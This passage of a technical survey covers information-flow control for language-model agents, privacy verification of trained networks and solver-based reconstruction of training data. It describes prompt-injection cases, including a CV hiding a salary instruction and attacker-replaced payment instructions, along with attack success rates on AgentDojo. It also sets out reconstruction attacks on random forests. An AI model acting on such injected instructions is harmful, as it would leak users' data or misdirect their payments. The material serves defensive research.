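Choices that depend on secret data are easy to handle incorrectly, as Garby and colleagues show with CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model writes a program to carry out the user's request. In a simplified version of their example, a public variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false if a secret bank balance is low. The program then sends an email if "rich" is true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, "rich" stays unchanged and public, so the email goes out and reveals this. The same kind of leak could occur in the LLMbda calculus through its conversation, which a program can change inside a branch that depends on a secret, so the calculus stops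 any program that tries to alter a public conversation there.

An observer may learn something from noticing that a program has stopped. The theorem permits this leak, which makes it *termination-insensitive*. It also has to be *probabilistic*, because models choose their replies at random. For any program and observer, if two starting points differ only in data the observer may not see, each visible outcome must have the same probability from both, except for differences that runs that never finish could account for.

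Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that the program finishes with visible outcome q from the two starting points. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the program stops early or runs for ever. The theorem says that there are numbers ω(q) such that

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ_q ω(q) ≤ 1

Suppose an agent replies "done" with probability 0.6 and "sorry" with probability 0.3 when sales are up, and with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 when they are down. The smallest possible ω assigns each reply the larger of its two probabilities. These sum to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the condition holds. If the probabilities when sales are down were 0.4 and 0.5, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the agent would violate the condition. A program that always finishes satisfies the condition only if μ and ν are equal.

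The proof constructs ω by defining a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes one the observer is not allowed to see. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting points. It also produces every visible outcome at least as often as the real program does, because skipped steps cannot stop the run. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

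The theorem still permits a program that finishes if a secret bit is 1 and stops early if it is 0. One run leaks one bit, and repeated runs can leak the whole secret. CaMeL has this weakness because an ordinary Python loop, outside the tracked part, restarts failed attempts. In the LLMbda calculus, a retry loop can be part of the program, where the labels cover it. A person who restarts a stopped agent by hand would still create the same channel.

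Garby and colleagues checked all their proofs in Lean. The Lean development includes the interpreter that runs the programs and calls the model, and a theorem that the interpreter's results have the probabilities given by the definition. That theorem assumes that the model's replies are independent random draws, each from a distribution fixed by the conversation so far. The noninterference theorem holds even if the model follows every injected instruction. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and they treat tools and data sources as part of the program, although real mailboxes and websites are outside it.

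Some tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, require a program to act on untrusted data. For these, the language has an explicit *endorse* operation that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot expose secrets, even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts. Both successes came from the same pairing of task and attack, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file and the attacker had replaced them. The program had endorsed the file's contents, so the labels could not stop the attack. The attack results cover stolen payments as well as leaked data, so they don't measure privacy alone. When there was no attack, the agent completed 65 to 75 per cent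 of tasks. CaMeL completed 38 per cent with its policies switched on.

### When every word may depend on every other

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that noninterference is too strong a goal for language models. Any token in a model's input may influence any later token, so a cautious analysis has to give every reply the combined label of everything the model has read. For example, once Alex's agent has read Priya's email, this labelling would stop it from even telling Marco when the canteen opens.

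Using separate conversations removes part of the difficulty. If the agent writes to Marco in a conversation that never contained Priya's email, the reply can have the label {Alex, Marco}. But the objection still applies to the many tasks that need information from several sources at once.

Štorek and colleagues propose measuring the influence instead of forbidding it. Their method, GIF, applies quantitative information flow to a model's internal numbers. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF considers small random changes, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one passage, and estimates how much the next token would reveal about them:

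GIF = ½ · log det(I + τM)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M records how strongly a small change in each direction shifts the probabilities of the next token. If there were only one direction and τM were 3, the flow would be ½ · log₂ 4 = 1 bit. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF calculates a flow of 82 bits from that instruction to the agent's recommendation, and 27 bits from the employer's own criteria.

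A Lean proof shows that the true flow is at most GIF plus an error that shrinks faster than τ, provided the model behaves smoothly near the given prompt. The guarantee is therefore local, and a low score does not prove that the secret had no effect. For example, replacing "sales rose" with "sales fell" jumps from one embedding to another, and a model could be insensitive to tiny changes around each phrase yet respond quite differently to the two.

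In practice GIF works as a detector, and it found nearly all the harmful flows across three benchmarks. Štorek and colleagues also used it to select passages for a small language model to judge, and this combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 at less than an eightieth of the cost. These results measure detection, so they are not comparable with the attack and task figures for the other systems. The proof does not cover the final decision when a language model makes it.

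Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, keep strict labels but have the model write a complete plan, in a restricted language, when it has seen only Alex's request. A checker then follows the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch, and either rejects the plan or passes it on to run exactly as written. It would reject a plan that uses the sales figures to choose Marco's press release. Because the checker runs before the agent reads the figures, its rejection can't reveal them. Girrens and Wang support the design with tests rather than a noninterference theorem.

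On AgentDojo, no attack on SPA succeeded in 949 attacked runs, but SPA completed only 29 per cent of tasks. Without the label checks, it completed 53 per cent and four attacks succeeded, so planning first provided nearly all the protection on this benchmark. The checks might help more against attacks designed to exploit a fixed plan. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, they reduced attack success from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent and task completion from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

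Most of the lost tasks ended when the checker rejected the plan, and SPA does not let the model try again. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a blocked agent a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might get approval for that one message, pass the data through a trusted redaction program, or complete a missing step such as getting a manager's sign-off. It can also read risky material in a temporary copy of the conversation, which returns only values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and is then deleted.

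Restricting an answer to a fixed form limits how much it can leak but doesn't make it public. The answer to "Did sales beat the target?" is one word, but it stays restricted unless the owner's policy allows its release. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a message that fails the checks can be sent only with an approval for that exact message, within limits the owner set in advance. They state that this does not prove general noninterference.

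In 1,320 test runs with three models, no attack on APPA succeeded, and it completed between 64 and 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. On a set of 20 corporate scenarios, unprotected agents completed 90 to 92.5 per cent of tasks, but 30 to 39.5 per cent of attacks on them succeeded, so the protection reduced task completion only slightly there. This depended on recovery, because when the researchers removed the list of ways forward from one agent, its completion rate fell to 35 per cent. However, the scenarios were designed to test recovery, and the 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks.

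### What the proofs take for granted

A guarantee proved about labels holds only if the labels are correct. In a trial with GitHub, Microsoft labels everything from a private code repository as private and trusted. If an employee pastes an outsider's bug report into such a repository, any instructions hidden in the report also get the trusted label, so the checks will let the agent act on them.

The checking program must also see every tool call. Microsoft's experimental version for GitHub's command-line assistant covers only some tools from one server. One uncovered tool with internet access is enough to allow a leak, even if the theorem holds for the others. The proofs for FIDES and APPA do not cover leaks through timing, even when every call is checked.

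Finally, agents often have to release private data on purpose, and someone has to decide when that is allowed. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel allows any message as long as the agent has read nothing untrusted, even if some channel members don't have permission to read the source. This prevents an injected instruction from triggering a release, but it doesn't prevent the model from releasing data by mistake.

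Shim and colleagues use a stricter system that intercepts every call that writes or shares data. They prove that protected records can reach a less protected destination only through an approved release. A language model approves these releases. It receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and checks whether the text reveals the records. If it misses a paraphrase, protected information can leak without breaking any rule in the proof.

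## Verifying the privacy of trained networks

Information-flow checks protect the data an agent reads while it works, but not the records used to train its model. DP-SGD protects those records only if the company adds noise during training, which reduces accuracy. A company with an ordinary trained network can ask the narrower question of whether any of the network's answers would change if one person's record had been left out of training. If none would change, for any person or query, someone who sees only the network's labels cannot tell from them whether a particular record was in the data.

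Researchers have adapted neural network verifiers to check privacy. These tools normally check one trained network, for example to prove that a small change to a photo cannot alter its label. A privacy check has to cover thousands of networks, because leaving each record out of the training data in turn produces a different network.

### One network for every record

The direct method is to retrain the network once for each training record, leaving that record out. Adult, a standard dataset of US census records for predicting who earns over $50,000, has 32,561 training records, so the check needs 32,561 extra networks. Every run uses the same random seed, so any difference between the networks comes from the missing record.

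Comparing the networks on one query is easy, but covering every possible query takes a constraint solver. Let N be the original network and N₋ the one trained without Anna's record. An engineer encodes the comparison as a mixed-integer program:

1. Each input becomes a variable between 0 and 1.
2. Each hidden unit of N computes a weighted sum z = b + Σ w·x. The weights are now fixed numbers, so this is a linear equation.
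3. The unit then outputs max(0, z). The four inequalities and the 0-or-1 switch described in the opening section express this exactly.
4. The same equations, layer by layer, lead to N's score for each class.
5. A second copy of steps 2 to 4 uses the weights of N₋ but the same input variables.
6. A final condition requires the two networks to choose different classes.

Any solution is a query for which Anna's record changes the answer. If the solver proves that no such query exists, the networks' labels cannot reveal whether her record was used in training. In practice, two separately trained networks nearly always disagree somewhere near the boundary between classes, so it is more useful to measure how far the disagreement extends.

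Each network with two layers of 100 units adds 200 switches to the program, so putting all the Adult networks into a single program would take about 6.5 million switches. Solving 32,561 separate programs with 400 switches each is also too slow. When researchers tried this on two smaller networks, running 32 programs at a time, they solved fewer than 5 per cent of them in eight hours.

### Sphynx and the networks it never trains

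*Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha et al., 2023) reduces this computation with Sphynx, a tool that checks one small region of inputs at a time. Sphynx checks whether N and every network trained with one record left out give the same label throughout the region. The region can be a single customer's data, all inputs within 0.05 of it in each feature, or the same data with every possible value of a sensitive feature such as sex.

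Sphynx combines many networks into a *hyper-network*, which has an interval in place of each parameter. If a weight is 0.49 in one network, 0.50 in another and 0.52 in a third, the hyper-network has the interval [0.49, 0.52]. A solver can handle these intervals with a small change to the program. If a unit's inputs are never negative, its weighted sum lies between the sums with the lowest and highest weights, so two inequalities replace the equation for that sum. The hyper-network also covers combinations of weights that no training run produced, which can cause false alarms.

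Calculating the intervals exactly would still require training every network. Sphynx instead trains 400 at a time and uses the values seen so far to estimate each parameter's range across all the networks. It stops once at least 90 per cent of the intervals have almost stopped changing. On three datasets of census, bank-marketing and credit-card records, it needed to train only about 7 per cent of the networks. For a network with two layers of 50 units on Adult, the census dataset, training time fell from 45 GPU-hours to 3.3, and the time to check one region fell from 2.7 hours to 0.35 seconds.

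Reshef and colleagues found that Sphynx's results matched those of the full check in 93.3 per cent of cases. Another 5.5 per cent were false alarms, which a sound analysis may raise. But Sphynx is not sound, because in 1.1 per cent of cases on average, and 9 per cent in the worst setting, it classified a region as private although some record did change a label. The 1.1 per cent is a share of all tests, including those on regions that were private, so Sphynx missed a larger share of the actual leaks.

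The solver's reasoning about the hyper-network is sound, and the errors come from the predicted intervals. Sphynx aims for a 90 per cent chance of covering any one unseen network, not all of them at once. For the largest two-layer network on Adult, the intervals covered 92.8 per cent of networks and missed more than 2,000. Most of these still gave the same labels, so wrong verdicts were much rarer. But a network falls outside the intervals when leaving out a person's record moves its parameters unusually far. The people missed are therefore likely to include those with the most influence on the model, whom it is most important for a privacy check to cover.

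### LUCID's confidence threshold

In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) went back to training every network, so their system, LUCID, leaves none out. It also covers all possible queries instead of one region. LUCID aims for individual differential privacy (iDP), which requires the DP inequality to hold in both directions, but only between one given dataset and its neighbours. They argue that a company training on patients' records may not care whether the same algorithm would protect a collection of images, and that DP makes it add noise for such datasets anyway.

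LUCID relies on the retrained networks usually disagreeing with N only where N has low *confidence*, defined as the score of the chosen class minus the next highest score. An input is *leaking* if N assigns it to class c and at least one retrained network does not. For each class c, LUCID calculates a threshold β_c, the highest confidence that N has on any leaking input. Above β_c, leaving out one record cannot change the label, so LUCID returns N's label unaltered. At or below β_c, it chooses a label at random, favouring N's.

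In the paper's illustration, class 0 has a threshold of 0.05. A query with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.2, so LUCID returns class 0. A query with scores of 0.52 and 0.48 has a confidence of only 0.04, so LUCID draws the label at random. With two classes, it keeps N's label with probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 50 per cent at ε = 0 and 62 per cent at ε = 1. LUCID adds more noise than necessary. Changing N's label alters these probabilities by a factor of only e^(ε/2), so LUCID could keep the label 73 per cent of the time and still guarantee ε = 1.

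LUCID stores each random answer and returns the same answer if someone repeats the query, so repetition does not average out the noise. An attacker can still get a new random answer by altering the query slightly, and each new answer adds ε to the total privacy loss.

### Finding the threshold

To find β_c, the solver maximises N's confidence in c over all inputs that a hyper-network might assign to another class. A single hyper-network for all the retrained networks gives a safe answer, but usually one that is far too high, because its intervals are wide. LUCID therefore uses *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot affect the result. In an example with four retrained networks, it proceeds as follows:

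1. A hyper-network for all four gives a threshold of 0.55.
2. LUCID groups networks with similar parameters, which puts networks 1, 2 and 3 together and leaves network 4 alone.
3. The hyper-network for the group of three gives 0.21, and network 4 gives 0.52.
4. The figure of 0.52 is exact, because it concerns a single network. None of the other three can exceed 0.21, so there is no need to examine them separately. The threshold is 0.52.

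This takes three solver runs instead of four, and the saving is larger when one run can rule out thousands of networks. LUCID can also stop early, because the highest remaining value is always a safe threshold.

Two further steps speed up the solver. The first adds limits on how far each unit in the hyper-network can differ from its counterpart in N. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is −x₁ + x₂ in N and −x₁ + [1, 1.1]·x₂ + [0, 0.1] in the hyper-network. Since x₂ is at most 1, the two sums can differ by at most 0.2. Adding this limit to the program lets the solver skip cases in which the units behave very differently. In the second step, LUCID replaces the switch with looser linear limits for any hyper-network unit whose output must be close to that of its counterpart in N. This can raise the threshold but never lower it, so the result stays sound.

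On a small network for detecting Twitter spam, a single hyper-network without these steps reached the eight-hour time limit with a threshold of 1.62 for one class. Limiting the differences between units lowered the threshold to 1.22 in eleven minutes. LUCID, which also uses branch and bound and the looser limits, reached 0.51 in 70 minutes.

### How much accuracy it saves

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four datasets with between 2,800 and 36,000 training records and at most 23 features. The networks had two layers of 50 or 100 units, four layers of 30, or a small convolutional design. Most test queries had confidence above the threshold, so few answers needed noise. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

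| Method | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Asking every retrained network, noise only if they disagree | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Noise on every label | 38.1 | 36.1 | 28.7 |
| DP-SGD | 42.3 (at ε = 0.02) | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| ALIBI | 28.6 (at ε = 0.02) | 19.3 | 2.7 |

Querying every retrained network loses the least accuracy, but it takes 25 seconds per query, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for LUCID. LUCID instead requires an analysis beforehand, which took 4.8 hours on average, probably not counting the time to train the extra networks. LUCID analysed one Adult network in about 20 minutes, whereas Reshef and colleagues needed about 45 GPU-hours just to train all the networks for that dataset. The loss of accuracy also varied. For the four-layer network, which detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 94.7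 per cent at ε = 0.

In the paper's headline comparison, LUCID loses 1.4 points and existing DP methods lose 12.7. The 12.7 matches the average loss for DP-SGD and ALIBI at ε = 0.2 and ε = 1, since neither can reach ε = 0. At ε = 1, LUCID and ALIBI differ by only 1.6 points.

DP-SGD also gives a much stronger guarantee. It holds for every dataset and covers the model's parameters, so the owner can publish the model or answer unlimited queries without weakening it. LUCID protects only the labels the network returns, one query at a time, for one dataset. Its retrained networks cover the removal of a record but not the addition of one, although either produces a neighbouring dataset. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that DP is stronger than iDP, and they include DP methods because those are the current way to get a guarantee for a neural network. ALIBI is a poor fit because it was designed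 for *label DP*, which protects only the label on each training record.

The DP-SGD results also look weak for the method. On Adult, it scored about 76 per cent at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 1, which is the score for answering "no" for everyone. Since a privacy budget five times larger brought no improvement, the network was probably trained with poor settings, and better tuning might well have narrowed the gap.

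### When the threshold depends on the data

A more serious difficulty is that the proof of the guarantee assumes the same queries receive noise whether or not a given record is in the dataset. Above the threshold, N and the retrained networks all give the same label, so one record has no effect. Below it, the random choice satisfies iDP at ε. But LUCID uses N's confidence and the thresholds to decide which queries receive noise, and both depend on the training data. Without Anna's record, the company would have run the whole procedure on the smaller dataset and added noise to a different set of queries.

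Suppose that with Anna's record, a query gets scores of 0.53 and 0.47. Its confidence of 0.06 is above the threshold of 0.05, so LUCID always answers "class 0". Without her record, the scores are 0.52 and 0.48, and the recalculated threshold is still 0.05. The confidence is now 0.04, so at ε = 1 LUCID answers "class 1" 38 per cent of the time. Anyone who sees "class 1" and knows how the system would behave on each dataset can be certain that Anna's record was not used. No finite ε allows an answer to have probability 0 on one dataset and 0.38 on the other.

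The problem is worse at ε = 0, because the wrong label then appears half the time. The problem also does not depend on the numbers chosen here. If leaving out a record shifts the edge of the noisy region at all, some query lies inside the region for one dataset and outside it for the other. The theorem holds only if the noisy region is treated as a fixed part of the system, as if the company had chosen it without looking at the data.

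To exploit this, an attacker would need a good idea of how the network behaves without Anna's record. DP assumes the attacker knows this, but a real one may not. A less informed attacker can still learn something from the noisy region by sending many slightly different queries and seeing where the answers start to vary. This shows where N's confidence equals the threshold, which ordinary hard-label access would hide.

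The same flaw affects any noise scaled to local sensitivity, as the median income example showed. LUCID's rule has this flaw because it adds no noise where the local sensitivity of a label is zero and full noise elsewhere. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that attacks using the mechanisms that supporters of iDP prefer can recover a significant portion of a dataset while the official privacy loss stays arbitrarily low. With well-chosen queries, the protected answers were more informative than unprotected ones would have been.

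For example, suppose 40 patients in some group tested positive, and a hospital answers questions of the form "Were there at least t?" under iDP with ε = 0. For t up to 39, changing one record cannot alter the answer, so the hospital truthfully says "yes". For t of 42 or more, it truthfully says "no". It tosses a coin only when t is 40 or 41. An attacker who asks about every t learns the count to within one, although the total privacy loss under iDP is zero. Repeating this for many random groups of patients gives counts accurate enough for the reconstruction attack that Dinur and Nissim described in 2003.

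Users cannot run arbitrary queries on a classifier's training data, so this attack does not apply directly to LUCID. However, it shows that a small ε under iDP is not evidence of privacy in the DP sense.

### Bounding every training run

Adding noise safely requires knowing how a prediction would behave on datasets further away, where two, ten or fifty records have changed. Training a network for each of those is out of the question. With 32,561 records there are already 530 million ways to leave out two. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024), in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, avoid retraining by analysing the training process itself. Their method, *abstract gradient training* (AGT), follows a normal training run and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Together these limits form a box that contains every model the run could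 have produced if up to k records had been different:

1. At the start the box is a single point, because the initial parameters do not depend on the data.
2. For each record in a batch, AGT calculates limits on the gradient that hold for every model in the box. It clips each component of the gradient to the range from −γ to γ.
3. To find the lowest possible sum of gradients, AGT discards the k records with the highest values and adds k imaginary records at −γ. For the highest possible sum it does the reverse.
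4. It moves the two sides of the box accordingly and goes on to the next batch.

Suppose a model has one parameter, a batch of four records has gradients of −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and γ is 0.5. The average gradient is 0.15. Changing one record could bring the average as low as (−0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.5)/4 = −0.075 or as high as (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5)/4 = 0.3. In a batch of 4,000, changing one record could shift the average by at most 0.00025, so large batches give much smaller boxes.

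After training, AGT runs a query through the network with the whole box in place of a single set of parameters. If every model in the box gives the same label, changing up to k training records could not have altered that label. Wicker and colleagues call such a prediction *privacy-safe*.

The analysis is sound but can be very loose. It allows for k changed records in every batch, although a missing record belongs to only one batch per pass through the data. It also bounds each parameter separately, so the box contains combinations that no training run could reach. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) measured the looseness in *Abstract Gradient Training*, using a model with 10 parameters and 128 training records, one of which might have the wrong label. Simple interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave a box with a total width of 340. Encoding the whole training run for a solver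 reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. Checking every possible wrong label confirmed that the solver's bounds were exact for each parameter. No solver could do this for a network of realistic size, so the larger experiments use intervals.

When the analysis uses intervals, one run takes two to four times as much computation as ordinary training. Wicker and colleagues applied the analysis to the last part of a network that detects disease in retinal scans, after pre-training on public data. For small k, well over 90 per cent of test predictions were privacy-safe. They also trained a small network to classify film reviews from GPT-2's numerical representations of them. It classified nearly 80 per cent correctly, and some of its predictions were safe against changes to as many as 50 records. Longer training reduced the number of safe predictions, because the box grows at every step.

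### Noise that changes gradually

Releasing safe predictions exactly and adding noise to the others would repeat LUCID's mistake, because a prediction can be safe on one dataset and unsafe on its neighbour. Wicker and colleagues instead use the smooth sensitivity of Nissim and colleagues. If AGT shows that a two-class prediction is safe for k changed records, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βk). Changing one record should alter k by at most one, so the amount of noise changes only by a small factor between neighbouring datasets. For (ε, δ)-DP, the noise is Laplace with scale 2e^(−βk)/ε, where β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)). (The 2024 preprint has e^(−2βk), which would give too little noise. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, use the correct exponent.)

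At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, β is 0.041. Suppose the classes are 0 and 1, and the system adds noise to the label and reports the nearer class.

| Basis for the noise | Noise scale | Chance of reporting the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity | 1 | 30% |
| Smooth sensitivity, safe for 50 changed records | 0.26 | 7% |
| Smooth sensitivity, not safe for any | 2 | 39% |

A prediction has to be safe for at least 17 changed records before this method needs less noise than the ordinary one. Many predictions met this threshold. On the retinal scans, the method kept its accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than global sensitivity allowed.

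Wicker and colleagues also propose keeping the ordinary noise and reporting a smaller ε for each stable prediction. This ε applies only to the actual dataset, so it is closer to iDP than to DP. Publishing it could leak information because it depends on the private records.

The smooth-sensitivity argument also requires that if AGT certifies a prediction for k changes on one dataset, it certifies it for at least k − 1 on every neighbour. The interval version meets this requirement when changing one record leaves the others in the same batches, because its limits for k changes already allow for the worst possible replacement. Ghitu and Wicker state that any sound box meets it, which is too strong because a sound box can be tight for one dataset and loose for its neighbour. For example, a solver that runs out of time may return much looser limits for one of them, and the amount of noise could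 then jump between the two, as it does with local sensitivity.

### From predictions to parameters

Each noisy prediction uses some of the privacy budget. Ghitu and Wicker extend AGT in two ways, one of which avoids this repeated use of the budget.

Their first method covers predictions that are numbers, such as house prices, which may have no natural maximum. Global sensitivity can then be infinite, and no finite amount of noise is enough. AGT still gives a finite range for the prediction after any number of changes, so the smooth sensitivity is finite too. On California house prices at ε = 1, the error was 4.5 times lower than with noise scaled to global sensitivity under pure DP (δ = 0), and more than 30 times lower with δ = 10⁻⁵. However, a simpler approach did better than AGT on the full dataset. It splits the data among several models and averages their predictions, so one record affects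 only one model. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the best results came from using AGT within that approach.

The second method, *abstract gradient sampling* (AGS), protects the parameters themselves. It trains the model normally, uses the box to calculate the parameters' smooth sensitivity, and adds noise to them before release. As with DP-SGD, the guarantee then covers every later query. AGS can also add noise at chosen points during training. The box then shrinks to a point again, because the DP guarantee already accounts for the data used so far.

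AGS works only for very small models. Under pure DP with p parameters, β can be at most ε/(6p), so the influence of distant datasets on the noise fades slowly. With 45 parameters and ε = 1, that influence halves every 187 changed records. With a billion parameters, halving it would take about four billion. Ghitu and Wicker therefore reduced each image or film review to eight numbers and trained a linear classifier on them.

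AGS beat DP-SGD in several of these tests, especially under pure DP, when both used the same batch size and learning rate. With separate tuning and the best available privacy accounting, DP-SGD beat AGS in every setting and came close to non-private accuracy at ε = 1.

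## Constraint solvers that reconstruct training data

Sphynx and LUCID use a constraint solver to look for a query whose answer depends on one person's record. An attacker can use the same kind of solver to find a set of training records that fits everything the owner has released, and if only one set fits, the attacker has recovered the training data.

The idea is older than its use against machine-learning models. In the attack that Dinur and Nissim described in 2003, the attacker knows everything in a database except one yes-or-no entry per person, such as a test result. The attacker asks how many people in various groups have a "yes" and receives slightly wrong answers. If an answer is 40 and the error is at most 3, the true count for that group must be between 37 and 43. A solver then looks for entries that satisfy all these inequalities.

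Census tables can reveal individual records in the same way. Suppose a statistical office publishes three facts about a block where two women and a man live: the residents' mean age is 30, their median age is 36, and the women's mean age is 21. The three ages add up to 90 and the women's to 42, so the man is 48. The median age must then belong to one of the women, so they are 36 and 6. For a whole country, an attacker would use a solver for this arithmetic. Statistical offices have long tried to prevent such deductions by blanking out cells. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that choosing the cells is a hard optimisation problem, because readers can often work out a missing cell from the row and column totals.

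### Why a random forest gives so much away

A *decision tree* sorts records by a series of yes-or-no conditions until each reaches an end point, called a leaf. A *random forest* combines many such trees, each built with some randomness, and averages their predictions. The prediction at a leaf depends on the classes of the training records that reached it, so common libraries such as scikit-learn store the number of records of each class at every leaf. Anyone who downloads the forest can read these counts. One leaf might show that, of the people under 25 with a previous conviction, three reoffended and one did not. A forest of 100 trees can contain thousands of such counts, all about the same group of people.

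Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, showed that a solver can combine the counts into a reconstruction of the training set. The following example adapts one of theirs. Four records have four yes-or-no attributes, f₁ to f₄, and belong to class 0 or class 1. The attacker sees two trees:

| Tree | Conditions at the leaf | Records in class 0 | Records in class 1 |
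|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f₃ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | f₃ = 0, f₂ = 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | f₃ = 0, f₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | f₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | f₂ = 0, f₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f₂ = 0, f₁ = 1, f₄ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | f₂ = 0, f₁ = 1, f₄ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker can reason as follows:

1. In tree 1, both class-0 records have f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0. In tree 2, one of them has f₁ = 0 and the other has f₁ = 1 and f₄ = 0. Written in the order f₁ to f₄, the two records are (0, 0, 0, ?) and (1, 0, 0, 0).
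2. In tree 1, one class-1 record has f₃ = 1 and the other has f₃ = 0 and f₂ = 1. In tree 2, one has f₂ = 1 and the other has f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 and f₄ = 1.
3. The attacker now has to work out which class-1 record in tree 1 is which in tree 2. The record with f₂ = 0 in tree 2 cannot be the one with f₂ = 1 in tree 1, so it must be the one with f₃ = 1. The two records are (1, 0, 1, 1) and (?, 1, 0, ?).

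The counts fix 13 of the 16 values. Eight datasets still fit them, and another tree might rule out some or all of the wrong ones.

Step 3 is the hard part of the attack. A count shows how many records meet certain conditions but not which ones, so the attacker has to link records between trees. This example had only two records to link, and both trees used f₂. If each of 50 records had its own leaf in both trees, there would be about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways to match the leaves of one tree to those of the other, and the correct matching would also have to be consistent with every other tree.

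### The attack as a set of conditions

Ferry and colleagues hand the linking to a *constraint programming* solver. This type of solver accepts if-then rules directly, whereas mixed-integer programming needs extra variables to express them. For N records, the main unknowns are:

- x_ki, the value (0 or 1) of attribute i in record k
- z_kc, which is 1 if record k belongs to class c and 0 otherwise
- y_tvkc, the number of times record k reaches leaf v of tree t as a member of class c.

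Let n_tvc be the count stored in the forest. The solver looks for values that satisfy these conditions:

- For every leaf and class, Σ_k y_tvkc = n_tvc.
- If record k reaches leaf v, its attributes meet every condition on the path to v.
- Each record belongs to exactly one class and adds only to the counts for that class.
- If several attributes encode one original fact, such as a person's age band, exactly one of them is 1.

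This is enough if every tree used every record once, and any solution then fits the forest equally well. Many forests, however, use *bagging*, in which each tree trains on a random resample of the data. The software draws N records one at a time and puts each back before drawing the next, so a tree may use some records several times and others not at all. With 100 records, a given tree has a 0.37 chance of leaving out a given record, a 0.37 chance of using it exactly once, and a 0.18 chance of using it twice. The solver must therefore also guess how many times each tree used each record, and many more datasets fit the counts.

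To choose among them, the solver looks for the most probable resampling. Let p_b be the probability that a tree uses a record b times, and let q_tkb be 1 if tree t used record k exactly b times and 0 otherwise. The solver maximises

Σ_t Σ_k Σ_b q_tkb · ln p_b

If a leaf has a count of 2, either two records each appeared once (probability 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14), or one appeared twice and the other not at all (0.18 × 0.37 = 0.07). The solver chooses the first explanation unless evidence from the other trees outweighs this difference. The objective does not account for whether the reconstructed records are realistic, so it does not penalise a record of a 20-year-old pensioner.

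### Hard in theory, often quick in practice

Ferry and colleagues proved that deciding whether any dataset fits a given forest is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every forest would therefore also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from a member of that family called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "u₁ is true, or u₂ is false, or u₃ is false", and the task is to set every variable to true or false so that every clause holds. The proof converts the list into a forest:

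1. For each clause, build a tree with eight leaves, one for each combination of its three variables. Seven combinations satisfy the clause, so give those leaves a count of 1. Give the eighth a count of 0.
2. Add a further tree whose counts are possible only if exactly one record passes through all the clause trees.
3. Allow six filler records per clause, which take up the other six leaves with a count of 1. A side branch in each clause tree collects the fillers for the other clauses.

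The record that passes through every clause tree lands in a leaf that satisfies each clause, so its attributes solve the 3-SAT problem. A problem with three clauses needs only 19 records.

This result gives a forest's owner little protection, because it shows only that some forests are hard to reverse. Ordinary forests contain so many overlapping counts that the solver can quickly rule out most possibilities. Ferry and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS (records of criminal offenders in Florida), Adult (the US census data used to test LUCID) and a set of credit-card customers. They reduced each dataset to between 15 and 22 yes-or-no attributes, drew 100 records at random and trained forests of 1 to 100 trees with various limits on depth. They scored each reconstruction by matching its records to the real ones as closely as possible, then calculating the share of attributes that were wrong.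 They ran each test on five random samples.

Without bagging, the error fell to zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. With 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver needed between 100 and 200 seconds on average. It could take longer with shallower trees because they provided less information. On the credit-card data, it took 6,040 seconds on average with trees of depth 4, and two of the five runs found no solution within the five-hour limit.

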